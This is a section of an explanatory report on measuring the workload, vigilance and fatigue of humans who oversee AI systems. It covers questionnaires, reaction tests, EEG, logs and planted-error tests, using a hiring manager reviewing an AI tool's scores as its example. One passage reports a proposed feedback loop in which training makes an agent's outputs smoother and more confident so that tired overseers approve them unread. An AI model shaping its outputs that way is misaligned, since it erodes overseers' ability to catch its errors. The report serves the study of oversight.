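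The manager's workload scores can be compared with published scores for other tasks. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, cite a meta-analysis in which scores for 174 monitoring tasks averaged about 52, and the middle half fell between 40 and 63. Scores for driving a car averaged about 42. The manager's weighted score of 69 would put her morning among the most demanding quarter of the monitoring tasks, while her raw score of 53 would make it typical.

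Said and colleagues also tested whether the scores change with workload. They pooled 1,160 questionnaires from 128 anaesthesia and intensive care staff who had read patient monitors in computer-based tests. Scores rose when the researchers distracted the participants and were about 14 points lower with a new display designed to be easier to read. This is decent evidence that the questionnaire can detect a difference between two tasks. But the participants had no other duties, and some tests showed the monitor for no more than 30 seconds, so the study provides little evidence about the sixth hour of a shift.

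No workload score marks a safe limit. Engineers call such a limit a "redline", and Hart wrote in 2006 that the field was still a long way from a useful one. Ratings depend partly on recent work, since a hard task can change how the next one feels and people tend to fit the scale to the range of work they have recently done. Some researchers attach labels to the numbers anyway. *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* treats 50 to 79 as "high", and an abstract in the collection *Sample records for workload assessment task* associates scores of about 50 or more with reduced performance in other industries. The average monitoring task already scores above 50, so it would exceed a limit set there.

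A low score isn't necessarily good either. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (2025), which covers real-time workload monitoring, notes that people can perform worse when they have too little to do as well as too much. But Hart points out that a vigilance task that seems undemanding can produce a very high score, because keeping watch while bored is hard work. The separate ratings help distinguish overload from boredom. High temporal demand suggests that the manager has too many applications, while high effort and frustration with little time pressure would fit a dull queue that she is struggling to attend to.

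Other questionnaires cover what the NASA-TLX leaves out. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single question with nine answers, from extremely alert to fighting sleep, and takes a few seconds. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire is much longer and separates engagement with a task from distress and worry. A researcher can also ask the overseer to mark on a line how attentive she feels. All of these depend on her noticing her own state and being willing to report it, and she may be unwilling if her employer reads the answers.

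### Measuring reactions

A tester can measure workload without asking for opinions by giving the overseer a second task. In a secondary-task test, the manager might review applications as usual while pressing a key whenever she hears a tone. The tester first records how fast she responds to the tone alone. If she is much slower while reviewing, or misses tones altogether, reviewing presumably leaves her little spare capacity. The extra task should draw on the same mental resources as the main one. Listening for a tone may barely interfere with reading, so a manager with no capacity left for more reading could still respond quickly.

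The extra task also adds to the workload it is supposed to measure. In Said and colleagues' tests, even simple arithmetic raised participants' workload ratings. The task could also encourage a manager to read less carefully to keep her response times down. Secondary tasks therefore suit simulations, where no real applicant depends on the result.

A person has to stop working to take the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), 13 students took a ten-minute version. A red circle appeared on a screen after random intervals of 1 to 10 seconds, and the student had to press the space bar as fast as possible. The test's main scores are the reaction times and the number of lapses, usually defined as reactions slower than 500 milliseconds. Testers can also count false responses, which are presses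 made when no circle has appeared.

Lapses matter because an average can hide them. A person who reacts in 250 milliseconds nine times and then once in 1,500 has an average of 375, which looks unremarkable, but she apparently wasn't attending for over a second. The students reacted significantly more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first. This is a small example of the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals, or detect them more slowly, the longer they spend on a monitoring task.

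The PVT is inexpensive, and faking a fast reaction time is hard. But the test takes ten minutes, in which the manager could review eight applications, and it is quite unlike her job. The circles appear every few seconds, and every one calls for a response. She never has to decide whether a circle is wrong, so the PVT measures her alertness but not her ability to tell a bad score from a good one.

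An older laboratory test is closer to monitoring because the person has to pick out rare events from a stream of ordinary ones. The psychologist Norman Mackworth designed it for Britain's Royal Air Force after trained radar operators began missing signals from submarines within half an hour (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). His observers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and had to press a button when it occasionally made a double step. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session.

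The clock test produces a catch rate for double steps, not for AI errors. Guidetti and colleagues note that a vigilance decrement can appear as slower reactions or fewer detections, depending on the setting, so the choice of score matters. An overseer with plenty of time for each case may lose nothing by responding half a second late, so detections are the relevant score for her.

### Signals from the brain, eyes and heart

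Questionnaires come after the work and reaction tests interrupt it, but a sensor can record body signals continuously while the overseer works. The most elaborate method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG doesn't measure vigilance directly, so researchers have to construct an index from the signal. Sebastiani and colleagues did this first with the 13 students.

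The researchers recorded each student's EEG through 61 electrodes during two PVT sessions, removed the traces of blinks and other disturbances, and cut the signal into overlapping two-second pieces. For each piece, they calculated the signal's strength in several frequency bands, including the alpha band, which tends to be prominent when a person rests with closed eyes. Because people's alpha rhythms differ in speed, they set the bands separately for each student.

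They then labelled the first minute of the test as high vigilance (1) because reaction times were fastest then, and the ninth minute as low vigilance (0) because they were slowest. A statistical procedure selected the combination of electrodes and frequency bands that best separated the two, and gave each a weight. The vigilance index is the weighted sum. Activity over the back and front of the head was the most useful.

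The researchers tested the index by building it from one PVT session and applying it to the other. The index fell over the ten minutes, as they expected, and was lower when reactions were slower. Its correlation with reaction time was −0.24, which was statistically significant but weak. Squaring the correlation shows that the index accounted for only around 6% of the variation in a student's reaction times.

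The second experiment used professional air traffic controllers (ten according to the paper's abstract, fourteen according to its methods section). They supervised a highly automated simulation of traffic around Munich and had to intervene only when aircraft came too close to one another. Each controller first did a 15-minute calibration run. During the first five minutes, the researchers asked two questions about the traffic to keep the controllers alert, and they labelled this period "high vigilance". They asked no questions in the last five minutes, which they labelled "low vigilance". They then applied the resulting index to two 45-minute scenarios, where it separated high from low vigilance with up to 84% accuracy.

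The researchers assumed that vigilance was low late in the calibration run because long, monotonous work is known to reduce it, but they reported no measure of the controllers' performance that could confirm this. The 84% figure therefore doesn't mean that the index identified 84% of the moments at which a controller would have missed something. The index may have detected boredom, the absence of questions, or anything else that changes over a quarter of an hour. The accuracy is also the maximum over all possible cut-offs between "high" and "low", whereas an employer would have to choose a cut-off in advance.

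EEG is burdensome for the wearer. The controllers wore 16 electrodes, had to limit their movements, and needed individual calibration. Two electrodes worked nearly as well in the simulation, which would make a lighter headset possible, but in the laboratory they were significantly less accurate than the full set.

Eye measures are less of a burden, since a camera below the screen can collect them. Pupils widen with mental effort, and people blink at different rates when they concentrate or grow sleepy. In the abstract mentioned above, researchers recorded the pupil size and blink rate of nine physicians as they reviewed an easy and a hard case. The physicians then filled in the NASA-TLX. Pupils also respond to light, so a bright screen can make a task look easy unless the tester controls the lighting. Eye trackers can also record where a person looks. This may be the most useful eye measure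 for the hiring manager because it could show that she never looked at the answers behind a red score, though not whether she understood the ones she did look at.

Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. If three successive gaps last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences between them are 50 and 60 milliseconds. A common score is the root mean square of these differences, which here is about 55 milliseconds. Real recordings usually run for several minutes. Variability tends to fall under mental strain, and a chest strap or a good wristband can record it without interrupting anyone. But it also changes with breathing, posture, exercise, age and illness, so a low value on its own could mean that the manager is struggling with the applications or that she has just climbed the stairs.

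Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, point out that self-reports of workload often disagree with body signals and with performance, and they question whether all three reflect a single thing called workload. An employer therefore can't use a heart monitor as a more convenient substitute for the NASA-TLX. The manager may report a very demanding morning while her heart rate variability stays normal, and both readings could be accurate.

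### Traces in ordinary logs

Software that records an overseer's decisions usually also records when she made them. An employer can use these records to calculate her time per case, her approval rate and how often she opened supporting documents, and can compare these figures between the start and end of a shift. Collecting the data costs almost nothing and doesn't disturb her work, but it does put her under surveillance.

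Mitchell and colleagues, who also suggested planting errors, make the fullest case for using such traces. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities oversight needs, because people who rarely have to intervene lose their skills and their grasp of what the system is doing. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves a smooth, confident summary without reading it closely, the developer treats her approval as a sign of quality, and further training makes the agent's outputs smoother still. They therefore want to use behaviour to measure how well oversight is working, and they propose several "signatures" of trouble.

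| Signature | Possible sign of trouble | Harmless explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as cases become more complex | The overseer has become quicker with practice | Earlier research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Overrides | She disagrees less often over time or as complexity grows | The AI is making fewer mistakes | Earlier research on alert fatigue in clinics; its use with AI agents is a suggestion |
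| Requests for evidence | She doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The screen already shows what she needs | New proposal without validation |
| The agent's style | Its outputs become more confident or easier to skim as she shows signs of fatigue | The developer has changed the model | New proposal without validation |

Mitchell and colleagues argue their case without an experiment and present no data on how well any of these signatures works. The harmless explanations are plausible. In Said and colleagues' tests, participants rated their workload about six points lower in the second half of the tasks than in the first, which suggests that people can find a monitoring task easier with practice. A manager who halves her reviewing time during her first week may be learning where to look, but it would be more worrying if her reviewing time halved between two and four o'clock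 every afternoon.

Time per decision is a more practical measure than the override rate because every case supplies a measurement. At 72 seconds each, the manager reviews 50 applications an hour and, with an override rate of 5.75%, rejects the scores of about three. Even if her true rate never changed, she would reject one or none in roughly one hour out of five, so an employer who compared her first hour with her last would often see a fall in overrides that was due only to chance. Fifty review times vary less by chance, but they record how long each page was open, so a manager who answers her phone with an application on the screen will look thorough.

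High approval rates are just as ambiguous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval. Some users turn on a setting that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever code the script contains. An approval rate near 100% could come from fatigue, which rest would help, or from causes that rest wouldn't fix, such as a setting the user chose on the first day or prompts that even an alert expert couldn't assess.

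### The workplace as a sensor

In a newer proposal, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) estimate an overseer's load from what is happening around her rather than from her behaviour. They apply this to a submarine technician who has to review an AI system's reports of possible cyberattacks while also helping to run the combat system. They describe the submarine as a sensor of its own operator, because its equipment already records much of what makes the technician busy.

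Conklin and colleagues count load as high if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels or objects, has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or if there is a torpedo in the water. Deep water and training exercises indicate low load. When load is high, the system would handle more of the low-value alerts itself so that the technician can focus on serious ones. It would estimate the danger of a cyberattack separately, since a busy crew may also be exposed to attack. Conklin and colleagues leave out some signals that might seem natural to include, such as how often the display changes, partly because an attacker could manipulate them.

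This approach is appealing because nobody has to wear sensors. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work that identified workload from body signals with better than 90% accuracy, but it required worn sensors and eye trackers, which they consider impractical on a submarine. An employer could likewise estimate the hiring manager's workload without sensors, using the number of applications waiting, the time left before the deadline and the hours since her last break.

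This design has not yet been tested. Conklin and colleagues say that their thresholds still need to be calibrated against recorded data and people's actual reviewing performance, and they call their central claim, that conditions on board predict worse human review, a hypothesis. Even well-calibrated rules would estimate the demands on the whole control room, so they would give the same reading whether a technician had slept well or been awake all night.

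## Do workload and vigilance scores predict missed errors?

Suppose the hiring manager's weighted workload score is 69 on Monday and 45 on Friday, and her employer wants to conclude that she missed fewer of the tool's errors on Friday. The scores support that conclusion only if four things are true.

- The score reflects her workload and not, say, her wish for a smaller caseload.
- People with a lower workload catch a larger share of errors.
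- This holds for people who review job applications, not just for people who fly aircraft.
- The link is strong enough to tell the employer something about her. A link can be real across 100 managers and still be almost useless for judging one of them.

Matthews and colleagues explain that American standards for psychological and educational tests similarly judge validity by how well the evidence supports a particular use of a test. Engineers have used workload assessments to improve the design of aircraft, which is good evidence for using them that way. An employer who wants to use the ratings to find out which managers are missing errors needs separate evidence for that use.

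Joost de Winter, one of those colleagues, would drop the first condition. He sees a workload score as only a record of how people filled in the form, which is useful if it predicts something important. A quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, might predict suicide even if its questions about health, friends and work don't measure any single thing. This position is reasonable, but it makes the third condition harder to meet. Without a good theory of why overload causes misses, the employer can't assume that findings from cockpits apply to hiring and has to test the link in hiring itself.

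The NASA-TLX's popularity doesn't show whether its scores predict missed errors. The 1988 paper that introduced the questionnaire had 7,941 citations when Matthews and colleagues wrote, and they suggest that some of these may be due to NASA's name and researchers' habit of citing what others cite.

### When people do better and feel worse

People usually rate a task as harder when they do it badly. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, accept this but look for exceptions, which they call dissociations. In these cases, people perform better on one of two tasks but rate that task as more demanding.

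Their participants tracked a moving target with a cursor, searched their memory for items they had just learned, or did both at once. Performance and workload ratings diverged most clearly between one hard task and two easy ones done at once. Participants performed better on the two easy tasks but rated them as more work, perhaps because coordinating two tasks takes extra effort. Of 30 statistical tests of this predicted pattern, 26 supported it and none went significantly the other way.

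A helpful display had a similar effect. When Yeh and Wickens added a marker that predicted the cursor's movement, tracking improved much more than participants' workload ratings suggested, because they now had a second thing to watch. If the hiring manager's employer added a panel explaining each score, she might catch more errors but find the work no easier. If the employer looked only at her workload ratings, it might then remove the panel.

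Motivation can also make workload a poor guide to performance. Yeh and Wickens describe an earlier experiment in which people who could earn a bonus performed better but felt equally or more loaded. In another, the demands exceeded what people could manage, so they lowered their standards, performed worse and felt less loaded. This makes it harder to use workload to find nominal oversight, because a manager who stops opening the red applications at three o'clock may report an easier afternoon than a colleague who reads every one.

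The same pressure can also affect people's performance differently. In one of Yeh and Wickens's experiments, people tracked a target with a cursor, and an unpleasant tone sounded when the cursor strayed outside a window around the target. When the window was narrow rather than wide, everyone felt a heavier workload, but the better trackers performed better and the weaker ones worse. A researcher could not have told from the rise in workload alone who was improving.

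Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain such results with the theory that felt workload grows with people's total effort and the demands on their working memory, while performance also depends on how efficiently they use that effort and whether their tasks compete for the same mental resources. The theory has a mixed record. An early version predicted that demands on perception and thinking would raise felt workload more, relative to performance, than demands on responding. In the 1984 experiments, 2 of 12 tests supported this prediction and 5 contradicted it.

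*Dissociations among measures of mental workload* predicted specific dissociations between workload ratings and performance but did not find them. When the task became harder, the ratings, reaction times and the sensitivity measure d′ all changed. But the ratings also rose when feedback told participants that they were further from their goal, and the other measures did not follow the same pattern. A manager who has just been told she is missing errors might therefore report a heavier workload even if her catch rate is unchanged. Because ratings and performance do sometimes diverge, but in ways that are hard to predict, an employer can't simply adjust the scores to correct for it.

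### How strong is the link?

Matthews and colleagues compiled correlations between NASA-TLX workload ratings and performance from studies with 101 to 342 participants. All the tasks demanded attention, so overload should have harmed performance. Only four of ten performance measures showed the expected link between higher overall workload and poorer results. The five measures that most resemble an overseer's work are below. A negative number means people with higher workload ratings performed worse.

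| Task | Participants | Overall workload | Rating own performance as poor | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-minute sensory vigilance task | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.24 |
| 36-minute cognitive vigilance task | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| 12-minute sensory vigilance task | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Noticing changes during simulated surveillance | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Spotting threats in the same simulation | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

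The cognitive vigilance task is probably the closest to reviewing applications, because recognising a signal takes some thought. On that task, the correlation between workload and sensitivity was −0.31, so differences in workload account for about 10% of the differences in sensitivity. If both follow bell curves, a manager with below-average workload has about a 60% chance of above-average sensitivity, compared with 50% by chance. In the largest study, the correlation was almost exactly zero, and with 342 people a strong link would probably have shown up.

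One reason for the weak correlations is that the questionnaire adds together ratings that relate to detection in opposite ways. In all three vigilance tasks, people who reported more effort detected signals better, but a high effort rating raises the workload score. An employer who treats a high score as a warning would therefore penalize a manager for working hard.

People's ratings of their own performance predicted sensitivity better than the overall score did, with a correlation of −0.45. Even so, using the manager's self-rating to judge whether she is in the upper or lower half of the group for sensitivity would give the right answer only about 65% of the time. Self-ratings also predicted little in the threat-spotting task.

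Overseers will miss some errors however hard they try, for example when the dashboard shows them a score instead of the answers. Psychologists call such a task "data-limited". Workload can then rise or fall without any change in performance, as it can when a task is so easy that people do it well at any level of effort.

### Which measure should the employer believe?

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested whether sensors avoid the problems of self-reports. In a simulation, 150 people operated an unmanned ground vehicle while looking for threats, changes, or both at once. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heartbeats and eye movements, and asked them to rate their workload.

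The individual measures were reliable, and several responded to differences between the tasks. But the analysis found no general workload factor. If all the measures reflected one underlying state, people who showed high workload on one would tend to show it on the others, but they did not. The study recommends caution in combining measures, especially when assessing an individual operator.

Some signals respond inconsistently to task difficulty. Matthews and colleagues cite simulations in which harder tasks raised heart rate variability and others in which they lowered it. If the manager's questionnaire and her chest strap disagree, her employer can't find out which is right, because nobody has an independent measure of her workload. It could only find out which better predicts her catch rate.

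A score also needs a personal baseline. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (De Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) compares mental work to lifting a box. Engineers can measure the force needed, but how hard the lift is depends on the lifter's fitness and training. Two managers given the same 200 applications may therefore have very different workloads, and managers with the same score may be under very different strain.

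Vigilance measures have had similar trouble. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most with only 10 to 30 participants, and concluded that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish controllers who have too little to do from those who have too much. Both may miss a conflict between aircraft, but they need opposite remedies. The review also describes a substantial gap between laboratory results and tools that controllers could use at work. The weak link that Sebastiani and colleagues found was between their EEG index and reaction times, not missed errors.

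### Studies in which scores tracked performance

In the patient-monitoring tests that Said and colleagues pooled, however, participants who got a task right gave significantly lower workload ratings. The new displays may explain some of this link, because they made the work feel easier and also helped participants reach correct diagnoses. The ratings might not predict performance when everyone uses the same display. Said and colleagues also warn against assuming a straight-line relationship between workload and performance, since very low demands can harm performance too.

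*Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload to Explain Variance* provides better evidence for monitoring one person over time. Participants tracked several moving objects while responding to a signal, and their responses served as a continuous measure of workload. Higher workload, both during a trial and before it, predicted poorer tracking even after the analysis accounted for task difficulty and past performance.

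Comparing each person with herself avoids many of the differences in fitness, training and use of the rating scale that blur comparisons between people. If her scores change before she makes a mistake, her employer could also have time to act. But a hiring manager, unlike someone tracking moving objects, can slow down or reread an application, so she may be able to keep catching as many errors, at least until the deadline gets close.

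*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the field's measures more generally and rejects the claim that the NASA-TLX is invalid. It also cites a meta-analysis of 243 studies on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. Of the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46, which is stronger than any of the overall workload correlations above. One possible reason is that these measures are closer to the task, since researchers often stop a simulation and ask people what is happening in it. An employer could similarly hide an application and ask the manager which qualifications the applicant had, because a manager who couldn't answer would have trouble explaining how she had checked the score.

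None of these experiments asked people to find errors in an AI system's outputs. An employer could test whether the scores predict missed errors among its own managers, but it would need to measure each manager's catch rate. Suppose the true catch rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and correlate at −0.5 with workload. If each manager faces ten planted errors, random variation will weaken the measured correlation to about −0.32. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the employer would need nearly 80 managers and nearly 800 planted errors.

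This kind of noise may also partly explain why published correlations are weak. Matthews and colleagues accept that better measurement could make the different measures agree more closely, but doubt that it would make them interchangeable.

### The comfortable overseer

Workload and catch rate can combine in four ways, and a workload score alone doesn't separate the columns of this table.

| | High catch rate | Low catch rate |
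|---|---|---|
| Low workload | An experienced manager knows which answers matter and has a dashboard that shows them beside the score. | A manager trusts the tool, clicks through the red scores and has an easy morning. |
| High workload | A manager reads every application closely and stays late to finish. | A manager has 400 applications and constant phone calls, and loses track of what she has read. |

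The two comfortable managers could give identical answers on the NASA-TLX. Both would report little time pressure, effort or frustration, and both would say the morning had gone well. The experienced manager would be right, but her disengaged colleague would say so because nobody had told her about the strong applicants she rejected. Some evidence suggests that expertise makes monitoring feel easier. In Said and colleagues' tests, staff physicians rated their workload about eight points lower than residents did. Giving up can also make work feel easier, as Yeh and Wickens's account of people who lowered their standards shows.

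A low workload score could even be evidence that a manager is disengaged. Suppose 20 of an employer's 100 managers are disengaged, and 18 of them report a low workload, as do 32 of the other 80. Of the 50 managers with low scores, 36% are disengaged, compared with 20% of all managers. An employer that treated low workload as a sign of good oversight would be reassured by managers who are more likely than average to be disengaged.

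The difference matters when the employer decides what to do. It could probably give the experienced manager more applications without much harm, but the disengaged one would only click through more of them. High scores are ambiguous too. Extra staff might raise the overloaded manager's catch rate, but they would mainly make the work sustainable for the manager who stays late.

A short planted-error test would distinguish the two comfortable managers. Ten errors are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, but they are enough to tell a very high rate from a very low one. A manager who catches 80% of errors has a 99% chance of catching at least five of the ten, compared with about 0.2% for a manager who catches 10%.

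### Do override rates and review times do better?

Logs record what an overseer did, not how she felt, but their validity needs checking in the same way. The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose the manager catches 80% of the tool's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct scores. If 10% of the tool's scores are wrong, her override rate is 12.5%. If the developer cuts the tool's error rate to 1%, her override rate falls to 5.75%, even though she is exactly as good at catching errors as before.

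Now suppose the tool still gets 1% of its scores wrong, but the manager stops catching any of the errors. If she keeps rejecting 5% of correct scores, her override rate falls only from 5.75% to 4.95%, which is about three fewer overrides a day at 400 applications a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, her employer would have to compare roughly 12,400 decisions from before the drop with 12,400 from after it, and each set would take 31 working days to collect. When errors are rare, most overrides are false alarms, so the override rate is a poor measure of how many errors she catches.

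Review times vary with expertise. A manager who has hired nurses for 20 years may know where to find an applicant's licence and notice within ten seconds that the tool has misread it, while a new colleague might take two minutes and miss the error. Comparing one reviewer's times across cases can also mislead, because hard cases take longer and produce more misses. An employer might find that the manager misses more errors in the applications she reads slowly and wrongly conclude that she should speed up.

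It would be fairer to compare how often a reviewer catches planted errors of similar difficulty when she works quickly and when she works slowly. Even this wouldn't show where her attention was. Aich and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers' lapses in vigilance don't show up in the logs.

### What a very bad score can prove

Workload and vigilance scores can sometimes show that an overseer was unlikely to catch an error, but they can't show that she would have caught it. If she must read a file to find an error in it, and she hasn't had time to read it, she could only have found the error by luck. Having enough time doesn't show that she read the file, understood it or was willing to object.

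In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a US health insurer, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 6,000 hours at the hiring manager's pace of 72 seconds a case. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who said that 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, which is less time than most people need to press a key when a light comes on.

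An average can hide differences between cases, since the doctors could have clicked through most denials and studied a few. But it still sets a limit:

share of files read ≤ average time per case ÷ shortest time needed to read a file

If reading a file takes at least a minute, the doctors can't have read more than 2% of them, however they divided their time. The same formula gives no useful limit when the average time is longer than the minimum reading time. If an application takes at least 60 seconds to read and the hiring manager averages 72 seconds, the limit is 120%, so she may have read any share of the applications, from none to all.

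Cigna disputes ProPublica's story, calling it "riddled with factual errors and gross mischaracterizations". In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), speeds up payments to clinicians and covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company also says that the review happens after treatment, so patients are not denied care, and that most pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). It adds that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

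If that is right, the doctors were not overseeing an AI system, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who signs off on decisions in bulk. A doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds, although the low cost of the procedures and the timing of the review affect how much harm a wrong denial does.

Even if the doctors didn't need the files, as a more serious reply would claim, a doctor's click wouldn't be a check on the denials. If the process simply compares a procedure with a list of diagnoses that justify it, someone may have exercised the medical judgement when writing the list, and the denials could be correct as a result. Similarly, the UK's data protection regulator doesn't count the psychologists who set up a hiring tool as involved in its later decisions.

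RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects to ProPublica's main example, in which Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that a doctor had ordered on a hunch for a patient with neck pain. The article says there is little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay, but that this is not a good example. Even if Cigna was right to deny this claim, that wouldn't show that its doctors would have noticed a wrong denial. A very short review time is evidence about the human check, but it doesn't indicate how many of the underlying decisions were wrong.

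A short review time sometimes proves less than it seems to, because the formula limits how many files people read, not how many errors they catch. If a warning on the screen directs a doctor to the most doubtful 2% of claims, reading only those might catch half the errors. Some mistakes are obvious without the file, such as a claim for a pregnancy test on a man with a broken arm. And if a nurse has already spent ten minutes on each case, the doctor's log will make the whole review look far quicker than it was. An employer needs to know what the errors look like, where to find them, and who else has reviewed the cases before concluding that oversight can't work.

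High workload scores are usually weaker evidence of missed errors than very short review times. A NASA-TLX score of 95 doesn't rule out a high catch rate, because people can perform well while working very hard. Slow reactions don't rule it out either if the manager has plenty of time. An eye tracker showing that she was asleep for 20 minutes would prove that she could not have caught errors during that time. If the tool's mistakes were visible only in the answers behind 200 red scores, a log showing that she never opened those answers would prove that she could not have caught the mistakes.

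## How much does fatigue reduce the catching of errors?

Suppose a test with planted errors shows that the hiring manager catches 80% of the tool's mistakes at 10 a.m. but only 60% at 4 p.m. A break would help with only some of the possible causes of this drop, but her employer will probably conclude that she is tired and give her one.

### Four reasons for a bad afternoon

If the manager has slept badly, she is impaired from the first application of the day, and a coffee break can't make up for the lost sleep. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, report that even a three-minute version of the PVT, the test of simple reaction times, can detect partial sleep loss. Its effects on reaction times are moderate to large.

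An overseer may have slept well but worked too long without stopping. Psychologists call this the time-on-task effect, and they call the resulting decline in detection the vigilance decrement. The share of errors she catches should start high, fall as the session goes on and recover after a rest.

An overseer may have seen so many similar prompts that she no longer reads them, which is called habituation. Habituation depends on how many prompts she has answered and how alike they were, so it can build up over months, and a good night's sleep may not remove it.

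An overseer may also be bored. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time. It also describes a flight simulator experiment. When increased automation left the pilots nothing to operate, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead.

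| Cause | When she misses more errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | From the first case of the day | Sleep, or a different shift |
| Time on task | Late in an unbroken session | A break |
| Habituation | After many similar prompts, even on a fresh morning | Fewer or more varied prompts |
| Boredom | When little is happening, at any hour | More to do |

The causes can also interact. Sleep loss, for example, makes performance fall faster during a long task. Aich and colleagues found that air traffic controllers' vigilance is affected by time at the desk, time of day and the passivity that automation encourages, and that none of these acts independently. They warn that models which treat vigilance, workload and fatigue as the same thing can't show what caused a decline.

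A test can separate the causes by changing one at a time. The employer could give the manager a break on half of her afternoons, chosen at random, and compare her catch rate at four o'clock on days with and without the break. If the break brings it back to 80%, time on task is the likely cause. If it stays at 60% despite the break, and even the next morning after a good night's sleep, habituation is more likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80%, the employer would need about 80 planted errors with the break and 80 without it.

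### What the laboratory found

In Mackworth's clock test, the performance of observers watching a pointer tended to decline. According to Klein and Feltmate, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their results could reduce or eliminate this decline, while urging them to be especially attentive did not help.

Other laboratories found similar declines. In one, observers detected about 85% of signals at first and about 75% later. In two others, detection fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes. *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. If the manager starts work at nine and follows this pattern, her decline will be over by about half past nine, and an employer who compares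 her first hour with her last will miss most of it.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether observers lose sensitivity (a lower d′) or only want more evidence before they respond (a stricter criterion, or higher c). In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

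Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that both could be right. From earlier studies and his own experiments, he concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, every two or three seconds, and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, while the criterion became stricter in every kind of task. By this rule, a hiring manager who sees a new application every 72 seconds should mostly become more reluctant to reject scores. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, including many where his rule predicted no drop.

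In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity comes from how researchers calculate it. Most people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms, so the false alarm rate has no room to fall. Suppose the manager sees 100 correct scores in the morning and 100 in the afternoon and wrongly rejects none of them. With the usual correction for zeros, her false alarm rate counts as 0.5% both times. If her catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, her measured d′ falls from 3.42 to 2.83. But she could equally have become more reluctant to reject anything, with her true false alarm rate falling from 0.5% to 0.08%, a difference too small to detect in 100 cases.

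Thomson's group tested the idea by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of other creatures, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the animals with responses to the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false alarm rates can create a false decline in sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance task.

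A simpler possibility is that people stop looking. Suppose the manager accepts a quarter of the afternoon's scores without reading anything and reads the rest as well as ever. Her catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, and her false alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.75%. Her calculated d′ then falls from 2.49 to 2.03 and c rises from 0.40 to 0.76, which makes her seem both less able and more reluctant, though neither changed while she was reading. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

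### Why people decline

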